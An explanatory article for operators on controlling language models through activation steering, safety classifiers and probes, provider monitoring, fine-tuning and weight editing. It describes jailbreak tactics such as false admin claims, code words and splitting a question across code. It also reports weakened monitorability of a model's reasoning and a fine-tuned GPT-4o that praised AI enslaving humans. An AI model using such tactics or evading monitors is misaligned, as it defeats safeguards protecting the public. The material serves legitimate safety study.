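Prompts work poorly when the model has to use part of a document and keep the rest secret. Suppose a clinic's assistant answers staff questions from a patient's record, and doctors may ask about the diagnosis but accountants may see only the billing details. The clinic can write these rules in the system prompt, but the diagnosis is still in the context, and an accountant can try to get the model to reveal it.

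Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, change a model's activations according to who is asking. They first ran the same questions and records with and without a prompt describing the user's permissions, and measured how the activations differed. The differences lay mostly along a few directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, whose activations contain 3,584 numbers, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

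PERMIT reads the activation's position along a small set of such directions, z = Rh, and changes only that part:

h' = h + a·Rᵀ(Wz + b − z)

The rows of R are the shared directions, and each permission level has its own W and b. When an accountant logs in, the clinic's program selects the W and b for accountants. Training on examples of permitted answers sets all these numbers while the model's own weights stay frozen. The trained numbers amount to about 0.002% of the model's size.

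The researchers tested the method on medical and administrative documents, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each role. They measured how often answers disclosed restricted information, and used an F1 score to measure how accurately and completely answers gave the permitted facts. The score is 1 when an answer contains all the permitted facts and no wrong ones.

| Method | Leaks, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | Leaks, Qwen 2.5 7B | F1, Qwen 2.5 7B |
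|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

On Llama, PERMIT stopped the leaks with almost no loss of useful answers. With the prompt, Qwen often leaked information and also withheld information that users were entitled to. Sun and colleagues then added attacks on Llama, such as a user telling the model to pretend he has administrator privileges. The leak rate rose to 14.0% with the prompt and to 1.0% with PERMIT. A user who lies about his role can influence the model, but he can't change which values the clinic's program has selected.

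The comparison favours PERMIT somewhat, because it had learned from examples of the task, while the prompt only stated the rules. Both models are also small, and a larger one would probably follow permission rules better. Strength mattered here too. The best value of a was about 0.5, and higher values suppressed permitted information too. Changing three layers worked better than changing one, but changing many more made the answers and the protection worse.

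Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. A leak rate of zero on a test set doesn't rule out rare leaks, and an attacker who studies the system may find some. If the diagnosis is in its own database field, the clinic's program should delete that field before the model reads the record. PERMIT is useful for documents that mix the two kinds of information, such as a doctor's letter that explains the treatment and the bill in the same paragraph.

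### Speed

Adding a vector takes little computation, but the serving software has to interrupt the model's normal processing to do it. Xu and colleagues measured the delay on a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. They used all-zero vectors, so the answers stayed the same length and only the processing time changed.

| Set-up, answers of up to 2,048 tokens | Many requests together, tokens per second | One request at a time, tokens per second |
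|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 7,563 | 67.8 |
| EasySteer, one layer | 7,244 | 58.6 |
| EasySteer, all 28 layers | 7,074 | 56.8 |
| EasySteer, three vectors in all layers | 6,854 | 52.3 |
| pyreft, all layers | 653 | 27.9 |
| repeng, all layers | 317 | 34.7 |

Steering every layer reduced speed by 6% when the server handled many requests together and by 16% for single requests. Xu and colleagues advertise EasySteer as 10.8 to 22.3 times faster than other steering software. That range applies to large batches of long answers, where EasySteer benefits from vLLM's efficient scheduling. For one request at a time, it was about 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the other software.

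Steering vectors can also slow a product down by making the model write longer answers. In Si and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, the refusal vector increased the average time per answer from 8.6 to 10.8 seconds, almost entirely because the answers grew from 324 to 403 tokens. By contrast, Xu and colleagues report that a vector against excessive reasoning cut the number of tokens by 40% and improved accuracy.

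### Access to activations

An operator has to read a model's activations to compute a steering vector, and change them while the model writes to apply it. An operator that runs the model on its own servers can do both. One that rents a hosted open-weight model can steer it only if the hosting firm passes steering instructions on to its serving software.

Researchers without enough hardware can work remotely using NNsight, a Python library for reading and changing activations. It can send their code to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service that runs models on its own computers. NDIF has hosted open-weight models including Meta's Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and is far too big for most university laboratories to run. The service gives access only to models whose weights are already public, so it doesn't help anyone steer Claude or GPT.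 It is also a research facility, so the shop would still need a production server for its customers.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer guides for their 2026 models describe no setting for reading activations or supplying a steering vector. Anthropic describes its effort setting as a way of steering Opus 5, but the setting is unrelated to steering vectors. A large customer might be able to arrange access to activations privately, but an ordinary operator cannot count on that.

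Closed-model providers probably have the technical means to offer steering, since Anthropic served a steered model to the public in 2024 and EasySteer already steers requests individually. They have a reason for caution, because operators could use the same access to weaken the model's safeguards. A provider could instead offer a few vectors it had tested, such as one for tone, and let operators choose the strength within limits. The shop would then have a control that its customers couldn't remove by arguing with the model, but it would depend on the provider to choose the vectors, test their side effects and replace them with each new model.

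## Safety classifiers on text and on activations

A safety classifier checks the conversation so that a program can block a harmful request or stop a harmful answer. Unlike prompts and steering vectors, it does not change what the model is likely to write. Anthropic has published two generations of such a system, called Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first relies on separate models that read text, while the second also reads the main model's activations.

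### Anthropic's 2025 system: separate models that read text

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two language models that Anthropic fine-tuned as classifiers, one for the input and one for the output. The input classifier determines whether the main model may answer a request. The output classifier estimates, after every token of the answer, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the program cuts the answer off.

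Anthropic generates the classifiers' training data from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted content in ordinary language. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and restricts help with purifying controlled chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and rephrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The training data also include harmless questions from contractors, so that the classifiers learn what to let through. Anthropic can cover a new danger by adding a category and generating more examples.

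Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours and filed 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The strongest attacks mostly exploited the marking scheme, by rewording a question until it sounded innocent or by getting very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected points.

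The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it impractical as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Human attackers spent thousands of hours testing the prototype but never tested this version, so their results don't show how well the version with the low refusal rate would resist them.

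### Judging the answer together with the request

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. An attacker can scatter pieces of a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to assemble them, so the question never appears whole in the input classifier's text. An attacker can also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. The answer then looks like a recipe to the output classifier, which does not receive the request that explains the code words.

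Such tricks make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This gap is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find versions that degrade the answers less.

Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, a single model that evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It used 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model had to process every answer. To reduce the compute, Anthropic added a smaller first-stage classifier, which is a probe in the final version. It screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only sends the exchange on to the second stage.

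### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns an activation h into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, b is a single number, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training on labelled conversations sets w and b. If w = (2, −1) and b = −1, an activation of (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and a score of 0.98, while (0.5, 3) gives 1 − 3 − 1 = −3 and a score of 0.05.

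A probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute h anyway to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

It is harder to train a probe to classify an answer while the model is still writing it. The labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may begin with an ordinary greeting. If training penalised the probe for giving that greeting a low score, the probe would learn to give greetings high scores. Anthropic therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so low scores on a harmless opening incur almost no penalty. Anthropic also averages the probe's raw scores over 16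 tokens during training, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole answer flagged.

In the final system, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final raw score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times Haiku's. Anthropic trained both on the same kind of synthetic data as in 2025. In its tests, attackers again looked for universal jailbreaks, this time with eight questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

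| System | Compute, older pair = 100% | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less compute than the older pair. It adds less than 1% to the model's compute if the older pair added about as much as the 2025 version did. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is estimated from so few serious vulnerabilities. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside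 the bounty programme did find some for the version with two text classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the improvement did not come from the probe. The rates also include correct refusals, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the rate of wrong refusals in that month of traffic.

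### Gemini's probes and unfamiliar inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt, and do not check its answers. Requests from attackers are hard to identify because security engineers ask many of the same questions. The researchers tested the probes on kinds of input that differed from the training data.

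The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens. It worked acceptably on short prompts like those it was trained on, but it missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code. This is because an attack of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only 1/9,000 of the average and hardly changes it.

Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the hidden passage, but each of the 900,000 tokens can then cause a false alarm. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The table compares this design with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received the prompt as text with an instruction to classify it.

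| Test | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
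| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The new design handled long prompts but still missed a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns and over 40% of those disguised as stories. Training another kind of probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources. The researchers got their lowest overall error by using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the remaining 8% or so of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error are wide.

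Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their results on long prompts also raise the question of whether Anthropic's probe works as well on conversations longer than 20,000 tokens, because Cunningham and colleagues cut theirs to that length when they compared probe designs.

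### Base rates and second checks

Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones (0.5% of 999,900), so fewer than 2% of the flagged requests would be harmful. An operator that blocked every flagged request would block about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one.

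Operators can run a second check on the 5,095 flagged requests. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent of the first's, it flags about 90 of the 95 harmful requests and only 25 of the 5,000 harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
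| Both must flag, independent errors | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Both must flag, second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 90 | 2,500 | 3.5% |

The third row shows the danger in practice. A chemistry teacher's question may contain words that trigger both classifiers, especially if they were trained on the same examples, and the second check then adds computation but little information. Blocking a request when either check flags it is vulnerable to shared misses instead. With independent errors, this rule would miss 5% of 5% of harmful requests, or one in 400, but if both checks miss the same requests, it still misses one in 20. It also nearly doubles the false alarms.

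The best argument for combining a probe with a text classifier comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who measured how closely the scores of different classifiers agreed on jailbreak attempts. The probe agreed less with the text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other, and adding the probe improved detection more than adding a second text classifier did. They chose the mixing weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are.

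Even a correct calculation holds only if harmful requests resemble those in the test, and they no longer do once an attacker finds a wording that both checks miss.

### What an operator can build around a closed model

An operator of Claude or GPT cannot attach a probe to the main model, but it can copy the parts of these systems that work on text. It can check the customer's message before sending it, check the answer together with the conversation before showing it, and refer doubtful cases to a larger model. It could also run a small open-weight model over the conversation and attach a probe to that model, but this loses most of the saving because the operator has to run an extra model to get the activations.

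OpenAI offers a moderation model that returns an overall flag and a score for each category of harmful content. It is free within certain rate limits, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers*. Operators used to need a separate request to get these results. Vaughan (2026), in *Inline Moderation Scores in the Responses API*, points out that the extra request added delay and doubled the number of API calls, and that an agent could have moved on to its next action before the result arrived. Since 4 June 2026, operators can get scores for the input and the output in the same response as the language model's answer.

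The newer option lets the model generate its answer as usual and does not block anything by itself. OpenAI tells operators to review the scores before they show the text or act on it. Blocking every flagged answer would be a mistake because, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a refusal can also trigger a flag. For example, a reply that declines to explain how to build a weapon might be flagged because it still discusses weapons.

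General moderation categories don't cover a shop's refund policy either. The shop could write out its own rules and use gpt-oss-safeguard to judge text against them. OpenAI released this open-weight model in two sizes in October 2025. The shop could also ask OpenAI's Decisions API "Does this reply promise a refund?" OpenAI advertises that API as ten times faster than its ordinary one.

A classifier's speed matters because most chat products stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens, the model writes 50 tokens a second, and a check takes 0.3 seconds. If the operator checks the complete answer before showing it, the user waits 8.3 seconds for the first word. The *OpenAI Moderation* filter in LiteLLM, a widely used API gateway, works this way, assembling the whole streamed answer before moderating it.

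The shop could instead check after every 50 tokens, which shortens the wait to 1.3 seconds. This takes eight checks, and if each one covers the whole answer so far, the filter processes 1,800 tokens in total instead of 400. If a promise begins in one piece and ends in the next, the customer also sees the first part before the filter can recognise it. If the shop shows everything immediately and deletes bad answers afterwards, the customer may take a screenshot before the deletion.

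Anthropic ran into a related problem in its 2025 test. The output classifier correctly flagged an answer, but the software around it went on sending up to 128 more tokens, so one report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. An operator should therefore test what reaches the customer, and its program should hold back any refund until the check has finished, whatever is already on the screen.

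### Refusals and fallback models on Claude Fable 5

Some providers run their own classifiers whether or not the operator wants them. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5 and on its answers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how operators can handle refusals from these classifiers, and describes no setting that turns them off. Claude Mythos 5, the counterpart to Fable 5, lacks these classifiers, but Anthropic offered it only to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

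The API returns a refusal as a normal response with a special stop reason and a category, which is sometimes empty. The categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms under the usage policy. A refusal may come partway through an answer, in which case Anthropic tells operators to discard the partial text.

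The category on extracting reasoning can flag legitimate products. If the shop's output schema has a field called "reasoning" next to "decision", the classifier may treat the request as an attempt to copy the model's hidden thinking. Anthropic doesn't recommend another model for this category, so the shop has to change its schema, for instance by asking for a short explanation of the decision.

In other cases, the operator can have another model answer. The operator can let Anthropic choose the fallback model by category or specify up to three fallback models itself. The response includes the name of the model that produced it. After a refusal, Anthropic's servers may send later turns of the conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour. If a streamed answer stops partway, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so a customer can receive a reply written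 by two models. The shop therefore needs to test its prompt and filters on the fallback model too.

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for refusals about biology, competing models and reasoning extraction even if the model has written nothing. It says it measures few false alarms in these categories. Cyber harm is not among them, and Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate security work can trigger the cyber harm classifier.

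### Misalignment monitoring on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for cases where an agent misreads its instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews the model's reasoning and actions during the task and can stop a conversation. The operator then receives an error and has no general way to resume that conversation.

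The extent of the monitoring depends on which API and features the operator uses. In the Responses API, OpenAI can automatically stop a conversation if the operator uses a feature, such as preserved reasoning, that lets OpenAI recognise when the conversation continues. Without such a feature, the system still monitors requests and can send alerts, but it does not stop them. The monitoring does not cover the older Chat Completions API. Since Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, an operator cannot build an ordinary tool-using agent outside the monitoring, but it can avoid the automatic stop by not using those features.

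After an alert, the operator can retrieve the identifiers of the request and response and sometimes a general reason, but not a transcript of the reasoning that caused concern. OpenAI says that a flag doesn't prove wrongdoing and that the system can miss problems. The reasoning has also become weaker evidence. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well reviewers can monitor Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models. The monitor can still see the agent's actions.

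OpenAI also varies the model's behaviour by customer. Its *Path to Astra* describes a stricter boundary for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, under which a wider range of cybersecurity requests are refused. Two operators who send identical prompts may therefore get different answers.

The review runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor can stop it. If the shop's agent has already paid out a refund, stopping the conversation doesn't recover the money. OpenAI advises operators to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

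## Changing weights: OpenAI's fine-tuning service and direct model editing

Fine-tuning, which trains a model on an operator's own examples, was the only way an ordinary operator could change an OpenAI model's weights. According to Arize's *The end of fine-tuning*, OpenAI first offered it as a beta for GPT-3 in mid-2021. The modern self-serve service followed in August 2023 with GPT-3.5, and OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had since trained hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI began to close the service in May 2026.

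### How a fine-tuning job worked

If the shop wanted its assistant to answer in the house style without a long prompt, it could upload a file of example conversations, each ending with a reply its staff had approved. OpenAI would then adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The sample job in the guide trained on 1,700 tokens and took about 15 minutes. When the job finished, the shop would receive a model name beginning with "ft:" to use in its requests in place of the ordinary model's name.

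OpenAI later added direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse. It suits matters of tone, where staff can easily choose between two replies but would struggle to write a perfect one. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI offered for its reasoning model o4-mini, needs no example answers. The model writes its own, a program called a grader scores them, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to high scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*, customers could combine several graders, for instance one for accuracy and one for style. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* reports that one early customer, Accordance, improved performance on tax and accounting tasks by 40% this way.

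The service was cheap for small jobs. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives a price of $25 per million training tokens. Training on a thousand conversations of 500 tokens each, three times over, would have used 1.5 million tokens and cost $37.50. Fine-tuning could also save money later. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists shorter prompts among the benefits, and the option of training a small, fast model to do one task as well as a large one.

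### The closure in 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until their base model shuts down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and their fine-tuned versions. Under OpenAI's November schedule, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on 14 January 2027. No base model that the self-serve platform could tune lasts longer, so a model trained on the last permitted day would be usable for eight days. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January shutdowns, although its policy is to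 give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

The same models stay available longer on Microsoft's cloud. The table combines OpenAI's dates with Microsoft's published schedule for its Foundry platform as of June 2026.

| Base model | Ends at OpenAI | Foundry training, existing customers | Fine-tuned versions end on Foundry |
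|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | Until at least 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | Until at least 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | Until at least 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | Until at least 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said fewer customers need fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and prompting is now cheaper and faster. This is plausible for tone and format, which used to be common reasons to fine-tune. It is less convincing for operators that had trained a small model to replace a slow or expensive one. One customer, who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano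 for its speed, complained that the untuned replacement couldn't do the same classification task.

There was also still demand for fine-tuning. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models.

Customers on OpenAI's forum objected mostly to the waste. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money spent on training GPT-4.1 mini would be lost once OpenAI retired the base model. Another pointed out that OpenAI's newer models had become more expensive, and a third suspected that the company was short of computing power. The customer who posted the closure email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* also guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money,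 and felt that fine-tuning had been a main reason to use OpenAI.

Breunig (2026) raises a different objection in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness*, arguing that the large laboratories increasingly train their models for a few uses and for the software they have built around those uses. If he is right, operators with unusual products are losing the means to adapt models just as those models become less general.

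### Low-rank adapters and what the customer never receives

A single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes far fewer. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). Their method freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

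W' = W + BA

If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Their product has the same dimensions as W, but it can only change the output along eight independent directions, so the adapter has rank 8. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training changes B.

A Microsoft guide to fine-tuning describes its method as approximating the original weight matrix with a lower-rank one. This is slightly misleading if the method is LoRA, which keeps the original matrix whole and makes only the change to it low-rank.

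The holder of the weights can add BA to W permanently or keep the two separate. If they are separate, the server can compute Wx and B(Ax) for an input x and add the results, so one copy of a large model can serve many customers, each with its own small adapter. The server can also adjust the adapter's strength by multiplying BA by a number such as 0.5 or 2 before adding it.

OpenAI doesn't say in its guides whether its service trains adapters or whole matrices. Either way, the customer gets a name and some training statistics, but not W, B or A. OpenAI saves intermediate versions from the last three passes through the examples, but customers can access these only by name too. The shop therefore can't weaken its fine-tuning by half, find out which weights changed, or move the result to another host. Customers owned their data but had no control over how long the model would exist, although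 OpenAI wrote when it launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o that fine-tuned models "remain entirely under your control". The shop can keep its file of examples and use it to train an open-weight model.

### Rewriting one association

Fine-tuning teaches by example and may change many weights slightly. Direct editing starts from one thing the model should produce differently and calculates a new matrix by formula. Let k be the vector that enters a weight matrix when the model processes a certain subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and let v be the output the editor wants instead of Wk. The simplest edit is

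W' = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W' by k gives exactly v. The edit has the same form as a rank-one adapter, with kᵀ as A and (v − Wk)/(kᵀk) as B, but its values are calculated with a formula rather than learned through training.

If k = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and W is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, then v − Wk is (−1, 1) and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

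| Input | Output before | Output after the simple edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at a right angle to the subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly similar to the subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit changes the output for every input that isn't at a right angle to k. In a real model, the vectors for two Paris landmarks probably aren't at right angles to each other, so an edit that places one in a different city could also affect answers about the second.

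ROME, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, reduces this disturbance for common inputs. It replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ in both places, where C is a covariance matrix that records which directions the layer's inputs usually take:

W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Among all matrices that turn k into v, this one changes the outputs for ordinary inputs the least. The covariance term C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, reduces the change for frequent inputs but can increase it for rare ones. Suppose nearly all ordinary inputs in the small example point along (0.6, 0.8). C⁻¹k then points almost exactly along (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to them, and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It still turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and it now returns (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. But it turns the rare input (0, 1), which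 the simple edit left unchanged, into (0.75, 0.25).

To get k, ROME runs the subject's name through the model after several random openings and averages the vectors at the name's last token. To get v, it searches for an output vector that makes the model complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This search uses gradients, but ROME never trains the weight matrix. Meng and colleagues chose the layer by damaging the model's activations and testing where restoring them brought the right fact back. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that this test was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. ROME may therefore work well without revealing where a model stores a fact.

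### Many edits and their side effects

ROME changes one association in one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes ROME's successor, MEMIT, which calculates thousands of changes together and spreads them over several layers. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open-weight model, MEMIT scored 85.8 out of 100 and ROME scored 50.3 on a measure that combines whether the edits worked, carried over to rephrased questions and left neighbouring facts unchanged.

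Adding batches of edits over time is riskier than making them all at once, because each batch starts from a model that the last one has already altered. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used ROME and MEMIT to edit models one fact after another. The models slowly lost earlier edits and general abilities, and then a single edit could abruptly ruin a model. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced some of these collapses to ROME's code, which mixed two versions of the vector k in the same formula. Fixing this prevented the sudden failures but not the gradual decline.

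A successful edit can also leave a model inconsistent. If an edit moves someone's employer to another country, the model's answer about where that person works should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested about 5,000 edits and found that the editing methods often failed to make these related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. The shop's returns policy changes every year, so this is a strong reason to put the policy in the context rather than edit the weights.

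### Task vectors and Steer2Edit

Developers can also edit a whole behaviour by subtracting one set of weights from another. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues define a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Adding a multiple of τ to the base model strengthens the trained behaviour, and subtracting it weakens it. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early open-weight model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same kind changed nothing, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. The method needs no examples of good behaviour.

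A task vector covers every weight and has to come from a model with the same structure as the one being edited, normally one with the same base. Customers of hosted fine-tuning can't compute a task vector because they have neither the tuned weights (θ_tuned) nor the base weights (θ_base).

*Steer2Edit* (2026) starts from a steering vector instead of a second trained model. It uses the vector to identify the attention heads and neurons that contribute most to a behaviour, then makes a rank-one change to the weights of each. The edited model runs at its normal speed on ordinary serving software. In comparisons with other steering methods on open-weight models, the paper reports safety gains of up to 17.2%, a 9.8% increase in truthfulness and reasoning that was 12.2% shorter on average, at equal performance on other tasks. The edits are harder to adjust for a single customer than a steering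 vector is.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Training a model on one subject can affect its behaviour on others. According to Arize, Jeremy Howard, who helped develop modern fine-tuning, pointed out in 2023 that Code Llama had become better at programming but worse at almost everything else. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more alarming case.

Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. The examples contained no hostile opinions, yet when asked about subjects unrelated to code, the trained model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised dictators. On eight open questions the researchers had selected, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were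 misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

In control experiments, a model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the deception implied by the original examples seems to have mattered. The misaligned model also refused harmful requests more often than a model trained to comply with them, so it had not simply lost its safeguards.

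Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that was most active in passages spoken by morally dubious characters and became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models less so. On this account, the model had already learned to represent such characters in its original training, and fine-tuning on insecure code made it respond more like one of them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

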